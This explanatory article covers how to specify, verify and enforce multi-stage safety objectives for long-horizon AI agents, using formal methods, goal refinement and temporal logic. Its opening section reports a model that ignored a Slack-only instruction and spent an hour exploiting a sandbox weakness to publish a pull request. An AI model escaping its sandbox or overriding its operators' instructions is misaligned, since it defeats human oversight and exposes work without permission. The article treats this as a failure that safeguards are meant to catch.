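# Specifying multi-stage safety objectives for long-horizon AI agents

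## What a multi-stage safety objective is

A multi-stage safety objective is a statement of what an AI agent must and must not bring about over the course of a long task. It covers what must stay true throughout, what must be true before the agent moves from one stage to the next, what the end state should be, and how much the agent may change along the way. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a task through a sequence of actions, usually calls to software tools such as a database or a web browser. Many controls on agents apply to one action at a time. For example, software blocks a forbidden command or asks a person before running a sensitive one. These controls may be enough for a task of three actions, but a longer task can go wrong in ways that no check on a single action will find.

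OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a problem. OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a model built to work alone for very long periods, the same one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. One of its test tasks was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), which improved its results considerably. OpenAI had told it to post those results only to Slack, but the contest's instructions ask entrants to submit a pull request, a public proposal to change code, on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. Its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, blocked it from doing so, and it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox before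 opening the pull request. Earlier models had stopped when they were blocked. OpenAI closed the request quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

In another case from the same account, each step looked acceptable by itself, but the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access to the model. Before restoring limited access, its researchers turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs (its models had been worse at this as runs grew longer), and added monitoring of whole runs. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be of low severity. The company gives no counts and evaluated its own safeguards, so the account is better evidence that these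 failures happen than that the fixes work.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight.

### A clinic moves its records

For example, a clinic might give an agent five days to move its patient records from an old database to a new one. The agent copies the records, verifies a backup, gets approval from the clinic's records manager, switches the clinic's software to the new database, deletes the old records, and revokes its temporary credentials (the passwords and keys that let it into the two systems). It spends much of the five days waiting for the copying to finish and for the manager to answer.

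Six actions are enough to describe the whole job. *Write* means putting data into a database or changing a setting, so the copying and the switch-over are both writes. *Verify* means restoring the backup on a test machine and comparing it with the originals. *Approve* is the manager's action, which the agent sees as a reply to its request. *Delete* means removing records, *issue* means creating a temporary credential, and *revoke* means cancelling that credential.

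The state is the condition of the world at one moment, or as much of it as bears on the task, such as which records sit in which database, which credentials still work, and which database the clinic's software reads. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on agents that run on large language models, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions from the agent's set of tools, each with the state that precedes it. A plan can exist before the agent has done anything. A trace is the ordered record of the agent's actions and their observed results in one run. The observed results can differ from what actually happened. If a copying command returns a success message after moving only half the records, the trace will show a success even though the new database is missing the other half.

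An effect is a change that an action or a whole run makes to the state, whether or not anyone intended it. An action can have no effect. In one of the replayed runs that OpenAI describes, the model entered a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out and changed nothing. An effect can also remain after its action is reversed. OpenAI reversed the pull request, but its effect remained in other people's entries.

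A stage is a part of the run with one condition that must be true before it begins and another that must be true when it finishes. These stage conditions must be testable. A person or a program can check whether a restored copy of last night's backup matches the old database record for record, but "the backup is fine" is too vague to check. A gate is the check between two stages that the agent must pass before it goes on. An invariant is a condition that must hold at every moment of a run, including in the middle of a stage. The survival of the clinic's records is an invariant because the clinic must never be without them, while the completeness of the new database is a stage condition because the database can be incomplete throughout the first day without harm.

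A failure like the one that worried OpenAI could happen at the clinic. Suppose that on the third day the agent runs short of disk space and deletes some large files, including the backup it verified the day before. On the fourth day, with the manager's approval and the new database in use, it deletes the old records, as the clinic asked. Clearing files is routine and every command is on the permitted list, but the clinic now has only one copy of its patient records, in a database that went live the day before.

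### Safety and liveness

Formal verification, the field of proving programs correct, has had terms for conditions on sequences since the 1970s. Leslie Lamport's *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977) divided the requirements on a program into safety properties (something must not happen) and liveness properties (something must happen). *Defining Liveness* (1985), by Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider, made this division precise. It treats a property as the set of sequences that meet a requirement, and classifies properties by how a sequence can violate them.

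A safety property is one that, if violated, is violated within a finite number of steps, and no later step can repair the violation. An example is "No deletion of old records before approval." If the agent deletes old records at step 900 and the manager approves only at step 901, the run has still violated the property. A liveness property is one that can still be satisfied after any finite number of steps, whatever has happened so far. An example is "The agent eventually revokes every temporary credential." If all the credentials still work on the fourth day, the agent may still revoke them later.

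A monitor, a program that reads the trace as it grows, can report a broken safety property at the step that breaks it, but it can't report a broken liveness property while the run continues. Alpern and Schneider define both kinds of property over infinite sequences and treat a run that stops as repeating its last state forever. A credential the agent forgot to revoke therefore becomes a violation only when the agent has stopped for good. The usual way to catch the failure sooner is to add a deadline. "The agent revokes every credential within a day of issue" is a safety property, because once a day has passed without revocation, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation.

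An invariant is the simplest kind of safety property, because a single bad state is enough to show a violation. Checking a rule about order also requires information about earlier events. A state in which the old records are gone looks the same whether the manager approved beforehand or was never asked. One solution is to record the history in the state, for instance in a field that changes from "no" to "yes" when the manager approves. The rule about order then becomes the invariant that, at every moment, either all the old records are present or the field is "yes".

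Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of this kind is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "The agent keeps the old records until the manager approves, and the manager does approve" combines a ban on early deletion (safety) with a requirement that approval eventually arrive (liveness). This result helps people draft objectives because a requirement that looks like a single condition often has one part that a monitor can enforce immediately and another that needs a deadline. The theorem does not apply to "At most one migration in a thousand loses a record", because that is a claim about many runs, which no single trace can satisfy or violate.

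Safety ordinarily means freedom from harm, but the technical distinction between safety and liveness doesn't depend on harm. A credential that still works a year after the migration endangers patients' privacy, yet the requirement to revoke it eventually is a liveness property. A rule that the agent must list its log files in alphabetical order is a safety property, even though breaking it would harm nobody. In the literature on agents, Dantas and colleagues apply "safety property" to any formula in temporal logic, a family of notations for order and timing, so their term includes requirements that Lamport would have classed as liveness.

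The distinction also matters because an agent can look safe by doing nothing. An agent that does nothing for five days deletes no record without approval and leaks none, so it satisfies every prohibition the clinic could write. The clinic can tell it apart from a good agent only by also requiring that something happen.

### The layers of an objective

The clinic's objective has four layers, which differ in when they apply and in what a breach looks like.

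| Layer | What the clinic requires |
|---|---|
| Throughout the run | Every patient record exists in at least two complete copies. |
| Throughout the run | No patient record leaves the clinic's own systems. |
| Between stages | No write to the new database until the clinic's access system has issued temporary credentials for the job. |
| Between stages | No request for approval until the copy is complete and the agent has verified a backup. |
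| Between stages | No switch-over until the manager approves. |
| Between stages | No delete until the new database is in use, with a verified backup and the manager's approval still standing. |
| At the end | The new database holds every record and the old one holds none. |
| At the end | The agent has revoked every temporary credential. |
| How much may change | The agent writes only to the new database and to the setting that points the clinic's software to it, deletes only the old records, and leaves the contents of every record as they were. |

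The requirements that hold throughout are invariants. Their main strength is that they do not depend on the order of work and still apply when the agent does something no one foresaw. Their drawback is that somebody must be able to observe the state at every moment, or often enough to detect any breach before it ends. Counting complete copies of a database takes time and computing resources, so the clinic will probably count them only before each deletion.

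The requirements between stages concern order, and they place checks where they matter most. A missing backup is an inconvenience on the first day, but just before a deletion it means that the clinic could not correct a mistake. The rule for deletion includes the phrase "still standing" because a condition that was true at one gate may no longer be true at the next, as happened when the agent cleared its disk.

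An end condition contains two requirements. The first is that if the agent declares the job finished, the state is as the clinic wants it. This is a safety property, because a false declaration violates it immediately. The second is that the agent eventually finishes, which is a liveness property. People tend to treat the two as one requirement, and then an agent that stops early and honestly reports what remains undone gets the same mark as an agent that claims success when the database is empty.

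The limit on change is the layer that drafters most easily forget, because it concerns things unrelated to the task. Someone planning a migration, for example, would not think to forbid the agent from altering staff accounts. A list of permitted changes still rules this out, because anything not on the list is forbidden. But the list may also leave out something harmless that the agent needs, such as a place for temporary files.

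The layers overlap, so if one is left out, another can catch the same mistake. When the agent deleted the backup on the third day, it broke the limit on change, which allows it to delete only the old records. Without that limit, the invariant about two copies would have caught the mistake on the fourth day, when the agent went to delete the old records. Without either, the gate before deletion would still have required a verified backup. But the gate works only if it checks for the backup itself. If it checks instead for a note in the trace saying that the agent verified a backup, it will let the deletion proceed, because the agent did verify one two days earlier, before deleting it.

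### Specifying, verifying and enforcing

Dantas and colleagues separate three problems that are easy to confuse. Specifying means turning what people want into a specification, an objective precise enough for a person or a program to decide whether a trace meets it. Verifying means deciding whether a given plan or trace meets the specification. Enforcing means responding when it doesn't; software may block the action, or stop the run and call a person. In the clinic example, drawing up the table is specifying, comparing the third day's trace with the table is verifying, and refusing the deletion is enforcing.

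The specification, the check and the enforcement can each fail while the other two work. If the clinic specifies "a backup exists" when it means "a backup that we can restore", a flawless check will pass a corrupt file. Even if the specification and the check are sound, the enforcement can be too narrow. Software that refuses every premature *delete* does not help much if the agent can empty the old records by overwriting them with blanks, which is a *write*. In the speedrun case, the specification was the instruction to use only Slack, which was clear enough, although the contest's instructions contradicted it. The enforcement was the sandbox, which failed after an hour.

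Verification can take place before, during or after a run, and the timing determines what it can achieve. A check before the run can reject a bad plan before it does any harm, but it requires a complete plan, which an agent working for five days in a changing clinic seldom has. A check during the run covers each action just before it takes effect, but not actions the agent has yet to propose. A check after the run can use the whole trace, but it is too late to prevent anything. Dantas and colleagues observe that people often confuse verification with enforcement during a run, because "runtime monitoring" may mean a program that only reports a violation or one that steps in to stop it.

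Researchers have studied the three problems unevenly. Of the 38 studies in the survey, 15 are about verification, 10 about enforcement and 8 about specification. The rest are background works, and one study is counted twice. The counts are rough because a single reviewer made the original selection, and a repeat search later in the year found ten eligible studies missing from it. Still, one would expect this pattern in a field that grew out of formal methods, where someone else usually provides the specification and the interesting work begins after that.

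Dantas and colleagues judge the whole arrangement by its safe success rate, the share of all tasks that the agent completes correctly without breaking the specification. The idle agent scores zero, as does an agent that completes every migration by deleting first and asking afterwards. The measure can be no better than the specification it relies on, and the clinic's is unfinished. "Complete copy" in the table might mean the same number of records or the same contents in every field of every record. An agent that lost every patient's allergy data would pass under the first reading.

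## Breaking a safety goal into intermediate conditions

The clinic's table lists dangers someone happened to think of, and nothing in it shows whether the list is complete. KAOS ("Keep All Objectives Satisfied") is a method for deriving such a list from the goal and checking it. It comes from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for and what it must therefore do. Van Lamsweerde's *Engineering Requirements for System Reliability and Security* gives an overview of KAOS, drawing on more than fifteen years of research and industrial projects.

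### When subgoals are enough

KAOS starts from a goal for the whole system, which includes people and machines as well as software. Analysts find subgoals by asking how the system could achieve the goal, and find the larger goal behind it by asking why anyone wants it. They also write down domain properties, which are facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the software does. For example, a train is moving exactly when its speed is not zero.

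Van Lamsweerde then defines what it takes for subgoals G₁, …, Gₙ to refine a goal G correctly, given the domain properties Dom:

- {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊨ G. The subgoals and the facts together imply the goal (completeness).
- {G₁, …, Gₙ, Dom} ⊭ false. The subgoals and the facts do not contradict one another (consistency).
- For each i, {every Gⱼ except Gᵢ, Dom} ⊭ G. No subgoal is superfluous (minimality).

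The sign ⊨ means that every run that satisfies the conditions on its left also satisfies the condition on its right. No run satisfies both "the agent never changes the old database" and "the agent empties the old database", so together they imply that no record is lost, along with any other statement. Consistency therefore has to be a separate requirement.

Analysts keep refining until each subgoal belongs to a single party (an "agent" in KAOS), which may be a person, a device or a program. A subgoal is a requirement if it belongs to the new software, and an expectation if it belongs to a person or thing in the software's surroundings. The software cannot enforce expectations. At the clinic, "no switch-over before approval" is a requirement on the AI agent, while "the manager answers the request" is an expectation of the manager.

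The party must also be able to achieve the subgoal. Van Lamsweerde lists the usual reasons why it can't: it cannot observe something the subgoal mentions, it cannot control something the subgoal constrains, or it would have to know the future. "The agent deletes nothing that a doctor will need next year" fails for the last reason, even though it sounds sensible.

### The milestone pattern

Proving from scratch that each refinement is complete is tedious. Darimont and van Lamsweerde (1996), in *Formal Refinement Patterns for Goal-Driven Requirements Elaboration*, offered patterns that are already proved complete, so an analyst can fill in a pattern's blanks without repeating the proof.

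The milestone pattern applies to goals of the form "whenever C is true, T is true then or later". It puts an intermediate condition M between them and replaces the goal with two subgoals:

- Whenever C is true, M is true then or later.
- Whenever M is true, T is true then or later.

At the clinic, C might be "the copy is complete", M "the manager has approved" and T "the new database is in use". The first subgoal is that whenever the copy is complete, approval comes then or later. The second is that whenever the manager has approved, the new database comes into use then or later. Together they guarantee the original goal, that whenever the copy is complete, the new database comes into use then or later. Deadlines add up, so if approval takes at most two days and the switch-over at most one more, the new database is in use within three days of the copy's completion.

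However, the pattern requires M to be true only for an instant, so an approval that the manager withdraws an hour later still counts. The pattern also allows the agent to reach T without M. An agent that switches over without asking anybody still achieves the goal "whenever the copy is complete, the new database comes into use". To make approval mandatory, the clinic has to add the rule that no switch-over comes before approval. That rule is a safety property, whereas the pattern's subgoals are liveness properties.

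Refinements also tend to omit conditions that must hold during a wait. Van Lamsweerde's example is a train that should move from one block of track to the next. An analyst proposes two subgoals, that the signal eventually turns to "go" and that a train whose block has a "go" signal eventually moves to the next block. The tool FAUST, which searches for runs that satisfy the subgoals but violate the goal, found one in which the train goes back to the previous block. The missing subgoal is that the train waits on its block until it can enter the next. FAUST searches only runs up to a chosen length with a chosen set of objects, so it can show that a refinement is faulty but can't prove it sound.

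### Obstacle analysis

A refinement can be valid and still fail in practice because a subgoal fails or something it assumes as fact is false. Van Lamsweerde and Letier observed in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (2000) that first drafts of goals are usually too ideal. In *Integrating Exception Handling in Goal Models*, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde trace many missing requirements to poor anticipation of what could go wrong.

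Obstacle analysis is a systematic search for ways a goal could fail. An obstacle to a goal is a condition that, together with the domain properties, implies that the goal fails. It must also be consistent with those properties, because there is no need to guard against conditions that cannot occur. To find obstacles, the analyst negates a subgoal, identifies conditions necessary for the subgoal to hold, and supposes that one of them is missing. The analyst repeats this until each obstacle is concrete enough to picture a scenario that leads to it.

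The standard example comes from an aircraft accident at Warsaw. The goal is for the software to enable reverse thrust when the plane is moving on the runway. Since the software cannot observe this directly, the refinement uses the turning wheels as a milestone. If the plane is moving on the runway, its wheels are turning, and if its wheels are turning, the software enables reverse thrust. The first statement is an assumption about the world, and the second is a requirement on the software. The assumption is false if the plane moves along the runway without its wheels turning. The wheels turn only if they are out and not blocked, and the plane is not aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water). Each of these conditions yields an obstacle when it fails, and the plane at Warsaw was aquaplaning. Van Lamsweerde suggests that the software could sense the plane's weight instead of whether its wheels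 are turning.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier call a set of obstacles complete if, given the domain properties, the goal must hold whenever none of the obstacles occurs. By that definition, the three obstacles are complete only if the analyst also knows that a moving plane's wheels always turn when they are out and unblocked and the plane isn't aquaplaning. Without that knowledge, the analyst can't rule out that the wheels stand still for some other reason. Completeness therefore always depends on what people know about the domain. This is a serious limit for AI agents, which often work in surroundings that nobody has fully described.

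Van Lamsweerde and Letier supply a checklist that makes this work faster. If a party needs information to do its job, that information may be unavailable, late, corrupted, out of date, forgotten or confused with something else. They wrote this about software and ambulance crews, but it applies unchanged to a language model that must remember on day four something it read on day one.

Some obstacles are outcomes that an attacker wants. Van Lamsweerde treats these as the attacker's goals and refines them like any other goals, assuming the attacker knows the whole design. In his banking example, a thief wants an account number and its matching PIN. Banks prevent repeated guesses at one account's PIN, but the thief can try one PIN on many accounts, so that no single account receives a suspicious number of guesses. This attack has occurred in practice. Checking each account separately misses it,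 much as checking each action separately misses a bad sequence of actions.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier tested the method on the London ambulance dispatch system, which failed twice in October and November 1992. They reconstructed the system's goals, largely from the inquiry's report, and derived obstacles to each of the lowest-level goals. These obstacles covered the problems that had occurred and many others that could have. The test is reasonable evidence that the method can identify a wide range of problems. But because the analysts already knew how the system had failed, it is little evidence of how many of the problems they would have found beforehand.

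### Refining "no record is lost"

Suppose the clinic starts from the goal that, at every moment of the migration, each patient record exists in full in at least one of its two databases. Because this goal forbids something and doesn't ask for anything to happen, the milestone pattern does not apply. A division into periods does the job better:

- The agent deletes nothing from the old database until it has compared the two databases and found every record in the new one.
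- The new database keeps every record it holds.

The two subgoals ensure that at least one database always has all the records, but only if both are met. Before the deletion begins, the old database has them, provided that only the agent deletes anything there. After it begins, the new database has them, because the comparison found them there and the new database loses nothing.

The goal fails if, at some moment, a record is in neither database, which means that the agent has deleted it from the old one and it isn't in the new one. A record is in the new database only if it was there at the comparison or the staff entered it there later. A record that meets neither condition must have entered the old database after the comparison and before the clinic's software switched to the new one. This happens if, for example, the agent compares the databases on the second day, reception registers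 eleven patients on the third, and the software switches over on the fourth.

So the argument relied on the unstated assumption that the old database doesn't change between the comparison and the switch-over. This is false in a working clinic. On van Lamsweerde and Letier's checklist, this problem counts as information that is out of date when used.

The clinic's existing gate would not have caught the error. At the time of deletion, the new database is in use, the manager's approval is still valid, and there is a verified backup. But that backup also dates from the second day and lacks the same eleven patients. The two-copy rule would catch the error only if it checked every record in the old database at that time. If it checked only the list of records to be copied, it would find two copies of each and miss the eleven patients.

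Van Lamsweerde and Letier describe several kinds of repair. The clinic could weaken the goal so that it covers only records from before the comparison, which would satisfy the logic and nobody else. It could have its software write to both databases during the migration, but the agent isn't allowed to change the software. Or it could prevent the obstacle by locking the old database against additions and edits. The agent may not do that either, since it may write only to the new database and to one setting, so the lock becomes the manager's job. The repaired refinement looks like this:

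| Subgoal | Responsible |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes nothing from the old database until a comparison under the lock has found every record in the new one, identical in every field. | The agent |
| The lock stays on from the start of that comparison until the old database is empty. | The records manager |
| The new database keeps every record it holds. | The clinic's database administrator |

The argument now holds because nothing can enter the old database after the comparison has begun. The wording also defines a "complete copy" as one that passes the comparison, so a copy without the allergy data is incomplete. If the comparison finds gaps, the agent fills them and compares again.

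The repair has its own obstacles. Suppose the clinic's laboratory machine sends its results to the old database overnight. The lock rejects them, and if the machine doesn't keep undelivered results, they are lost, this time because of a safeguard. The clinic could have the machine store and resend them, or choose a night when no results are due. In van Lamsweerde and Letier's method, the process can end when the remaining obstacles are judged acceptable, based on an analysis of risk and cost.

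The table leaves out a fresh backup made under the lock because the three subgoals imply the goal without it, and the rule of minimality therefore excludes it. The clinic should still make one in case a subgoal fails, a possibility that minimality doesn't cover. Van Lamsweerde and Letier call this kind of addition strong mitigation because it secures the larger goal even when a subgoal has failed. In their example of a mine, pumps are supposed to keep the water down, and an alarm gets the miners out if the pumps can't keep up.

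### What planning adds

Refining a goal yields conditions, but not the actions that bring them about. Planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions, can supply those. In classical planning, the state is a set of facts, and each action has preconditions (facts that must be true before it) and effects (facts that it makes true or false). A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the goal holds at the end. A program can check this by stepping through the plan, provided the actions are described correctly. Classical planning assumes that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects, but a real software tool may change others.

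KAOS describes operations in a similar way but separates two kinds of precondition. A domain precondition states when an operation makes sense, and a required precondition states when a goal permits it. For opening train doors, the domain precondition is that the doors are closed. The required preconditions are that the measured speed is zero and the train is at a platform, and they come from goals about passengers. For the clinic's *delete*, the domain precondition is that there are records to delete, while the comparison, the lock and the approval are required preconditions. A planner given only the domain preconditions can return a valid plan that deletes the records without anyone's approval.

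Hierarchical task networks use human knowledge about how to do a job. A designer writes methods that break a large task into smaller ones, often in a fixed order, and the planner applies the methods until only basic actions remain. For example, a method might break "retire the old database" into "lock, compare, switch over, delete". The planner considers only plans that some method produces, so a method can include a safe order of work. But the steps of a method don't have to imply any goal, and if the designer forgot the lock, every plan will lack it. The methods also restrict only the planner, so an agent that can call the database directly can ignore them.

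Methods and milestones describe ways of doing a task, whereas a landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every valid plan for the task. In *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (2004), Jörg Hoffmann, Julie Porteous and Laura Sebastia proved that deciding whether a fact is a landmark is, in general, as hard as planning itself. They therefore used a test that takes less computation. They removed from the model all the actions that make the fact true, and treated every other fact as permanent once some action had made it true. If the goal can't be reached in this simplified model, the fact is a landmark. If it can, the fact may or may not be one.

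Landmarks are necessary for finishing the task, but reaching them doesn't show that the agent acted safely, even though a program can find them and they look like natural stages. One landmark of the migration is that the agent holds a working credential for the old database, since it can neither read nor delete records without one. The agent can also do the most damage while it holds that credential. "A verified backup exists" isn't a landmark of the bare task, because an agent can copy, switch over and delete without making a backup. A landmark also needs to be true only once, so a check of that kind for the backup would pass because it existed on the second day, even though the agent deleted it on the third.

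The connection becomes useful if the clinic first adds its required preconditions to the model. Approval should then be a landmark of the task, and if it isn't, some plan can reach the goal without it. For example, if only *delete* has approval as a precondition and *write* can overwrite old records with blanks, a planner can still empty the old database after the manager's approval is removed from the model. The planner can find this workaround without anyone anticipating it, but only if someone has described *write* accurately enough in the model.

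### Milestones in the agent systems of 2026

Long tasks have made decomposition popular again among people who build agents, but they mostly use it to complete tasks rather than to make them safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on robots that handle objects, defines procedural safety as preserving a task's order, preconditions, constraints and possibility of recovery from the start of a run to its end. The survey finds that capability benchmarks are insufficient for measuring this, and it doesn't count success at a task as evidence of safety. The same caution applies equally to agents that handle files.

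OneDayAgent (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a harness, meaning software that organises the work of a language model. It handles everyday requests that involve web searches, files and a finished product such as a report. It splits a request into at most six subtasks, carries them out in order, combines the results, and then has a model compare the product with the original request. If the model finds a defect, the harness repairs that part and checks again. Zheng and colleagues include the final check because completing every subtask doesn't guarantee that the product meets the request. In KAOS terms, the refinement hasn't been shown to be complete, so the final check substitutes for that proof.

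They tested the harness on the 104 tasks of AgentIF-OneDay, a benchmark in which a language model grades the results against fixed criteria. All four versions in the comparison ran on the same model, GLM-5.2:

| Version | Score (0 to 1) | Mean time per task | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subtasks nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 minutes | 52 |
| Subtasks only | 0.804 | 38.1 minutes | 54 |
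| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 minutes | 51 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 minutes | 58 |

Splitting the task and checking the result each helped, but the check used far fewer resources. Using both instead of either one alone gained less than the equivalent of two tasks out of 104, which is too little to support a strong conclusion. On 12 tasks, the version with neither feature did better than the version with both. The final check looks for missing requirements and inconsistent files after the work is finished. It could notice that a report lacks a chapter, but it would run too late to prevent unsafe actions along the way, such as the agent deleting something.

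*INTERLOCK* (Hao, He and colleagues, 2026) approaches the problem through training. It targets agents that do one thing correctly but neglect the consequences, for instance by booking the right flight without updating the schedule and the budget. It represents a task as a graph with three kinds of link. The first ties a decision to the evidence and rules behind it, the second connects decisions that must be jointly feasible, and the third ties a decision to every record that must reflect it. From the graph, language models generate a workspace full of files, a short request, and a private list of criteria. A reviewing step traces each link through all three, so that an obligation cannot drop out of both the request and the criteria unnoticed. The graph is used to build and grade practice tasks, but the agent never sees it and gets no checkpoints from it while working.

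Another model then judges the finished workspace, running scripts where necessary. Hao and colleagues kept only the runs that met every mandatory criterion and trained each of two models on 8,957 of its own. On AutomationBench, a separate set of 600 tasks, one model's completion rate rose from 14.3% to 18.3% and the other's from 9.0% to 13.5%. Both also improved on two further benchmarks of professional work. These are real gains on tasks that other people wrote, though the better model still fails more than four in five AutomationBench tasks.

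Interlock comes closer to safety than OneDayAgent does, because the rules behind a decision can include rules about authorisation, so a criterion can test whether the agent respected them. But Hao and colleagues measured completion, and acceptance depends on comparing the workspace at the end with the workspace at the beginning. A run in which the agent deletes the only backup and restores it an hour later can end with exactly the right files.

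The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (NorthCUA Team, 2026) describes NorthCUA, a system for training agents that operate a computer through its screen. When ordinary attempts at a task keep failing, the system saves the state of the software and the agent's context at milestones it has verified. Later attempts start from these milestones and try different ways of finishing, so that the system can collect successful runs as training material. An evaluator reads the record of each run and inspects the live software to judge whether the agent completed the task and how well it worked. In the report's invoice example, the evaluator opens the exported PDF to see whether the overdue invoices are highlighted.

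The largest NorthCUA model did better than two much larger models on standard tests of desktop and web tasks. Those results measure task completion and don't separate the effect of the milestones from that of the rest of the training. "Execution quality" might cover some careless behaviour, but an agent can work carefully and still do something it isn't permitted to do. An agent also can't rely on returning to a milestone outside the practice environment, because restoring a saved state can bring back a spreadsheet but cannot unsend an email.

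The same machinery could still carry safety conditions. The boundary between two subtasks in OneDayAgent would be an obvious place for a gate. At present, each subtask passes on only its answer and a list of the files it produced, not its detailed trace. If an agent deleted a backup in its third subtask, that information would reach the fourth only if the third subtask's answer mentioned it.

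## Writing conditions on the order and timing of actions

The clinic's subgoals are written in English, and English sentences about order often have several readings. "No delete until verify" leaves open whether the agent has to verify at all, and whether one verification covers the rest of the run. Linear temporal logic (LTL) removes such ambiguities. It extends ordinary logic with a few operators for order, so that a program can decide whether a trace satisfies a condition.

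Amir Pnueli introduced LTL to computer science in 1977. Its formulas describe infinite sequences, so some change meaning when applied to an agent's run, which ends. De Giacomo and Vardi examined the same notation on finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013). Dantas and colleagues use this finite version, LTLf, to define when an agent's plan is safe.

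### The operators

A formula starts from statements that are true or false at a single step. Here *delete* stands for "the agent's action at this step is a delete", and likewise for the clinic's other five actions. Each step contains exactly one action. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". The temporal operators relate one step to later ones:

| Operator | Symbols | Holds at step i when |
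|---|---|---|
| Next | X p | there is a step i+1, and p holds there |
| Weak next | Xʷ p | there is no step i+1, or p holds there |
| Eventually | F p | p holds at step i or some later step |
| Always | G p | p holds at step i and every later step |
| Until | p U q | q holds at some step j, no earlier than i, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including j |
| Weak until | p W q | p U q holds, or p holds from step i to the end of the trace |

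A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first step.

The clinic could write its rule with either kind of until. An agent that never deletes or verifies anything breaks ¬*delete* U *verify* but satisfies ¬*delete* W *verify*. Weak until suits a prohibition better, because an idle agent has failed to do its work but hasn't done anything prohibited. The clinic can require verification separately with F *verify*, and the two rules together are equivalent to the rule with U. This is a simple case of Alpern and Schneider's theorem, with the weak rule as the safety part and F *verify* as the liveness part.

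Some formulas require less on a finite trace than they appear to. Suppose the clinic wants regular progress reports and writes G F *report*, "always, eventually, a report". On an endless trace, this requires the agent to keep reporting forever. On a finite trace, the formula must also hold at the last step, where "eventually" has no later steps to refer to, so the last action has to be a report. That report also satisfies the formula at every earlier step, so the agent could comply by reporting only once, at the end.

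De Giacomo and Vardi showed that LTLf can't express some rules about the order of actions. For example, it can't express "after every second write, the next action is a verify" if the agent may take any action after the other writes, because that requires tracking whether the number of writes is odd or even. They proposed an extension, LDLf, that can express such rules by adding regular expressions, the sequence patterns used in text search. Deciding whether any trace can satisfy a formula is equally hard in both logics (PSPACE-complete).

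Whoever writes the condition also has to decide which tool calls count as a *verify*. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses LTLf conditions on agents' tool calls and requires each basic statement to be a deterministic test. A test can use the tool's name, the text of an argument, the result, or a running count of calls. If the clinic tests only the tool's name, a comparison that finds 300 missing records will count as a verification. The test should use the result instead, so the monitor can't evaluate it until the tool has returned.

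### Common patterns

People who write such formulas for the first time tend to get them wrong, but most requirements take one of a few forms. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), were concerned that tools for automatic verification had been slow to spread from research into practice, and they offered developers a catalogue of patterns. Three of the patterns cover most of the clinic's table:

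| Pattern | Formula | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Absence: p never happens | G ¬p | No patient record leaves the clinic's systems. |
| Precedence: no p before the first q | ¬p W q | No switch-over before the manager approves. |
| Response: a q follows every p | G (p → F q) | The agent revokes every credential it was issued. |

The milestone pattern from KAOS replaces one response with two.

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the trace where it applies. The scope may be the whole trace, the part before or after some event, or a stretch between two events. The catalogue's companion web page, Specification Patterns' *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, gives a formula for each combination of pattern and scope.

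The scopes "between Q and R" and "after Q until R" differ when R never follows Q. Suppose the clinic forbids deletions *between* a write and the next verification. An agent that writes, deletes and never verifies again satisfies this rule, because the scope covers only periods that end in a verification. If the clinic instead forbids deletions *after* a write *until* the next verification, the same agent breaks the rule as soon as it deletes.

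### The stale backup

Consider the trace *verify, write, approve, delete*. It satisfies the precedence rule ¬*delete* W *verify*, since the agent verified before it deleted anything. But the agent then wrote more data, so the verified backup is out of date by the time of the deletion. To prevent this, the clinic adds a freshness rule, "after every write, no delete until verify":

G (*write* → (¬*delete* W *verify*))

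It should also keep the precedence rule, because the freshness rule alone would allow a run that begins with a deletion, before any write.

A program can turn any LTLf formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one action at a time. For the two rules together, three states are enough:

| State | After *write* | After *verify* | After *delete* | After any other action |
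|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Unverified | Verified | Broken | Unverified |
| Verified | Unverified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

A trace satisfies both rules unless it leads to Broken. In the example, *verify* moves the automaton to Verified, *write* moves it back to Unverified, *approve* leaves it there, and *delete* moves it to Broken. The automaton for the precedence rule alone differs only in that a write in the Verified state leaves it in Verified.

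Checking an action takes one table lookup, however long the run has been. Building the automaton is more computationally demanding. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give an algorithm that, in the worst case, produces an automaton exponentially larger than the formula.

One way to reduce this computation is to write conditions about the past. Both of the clinic's rules fit into one sentence: "At every delete so far, the agent had already verified and had not written since." This is also closer to the question someone asks at a gate. De Giacomo et al. (2020), in *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, found that automata for such formulas take exponentially less computation to build than those for LTLf. To get this saving, people have to write the condition about the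 past from the start, because converting formulas between the two forms also takes a lot of computation.

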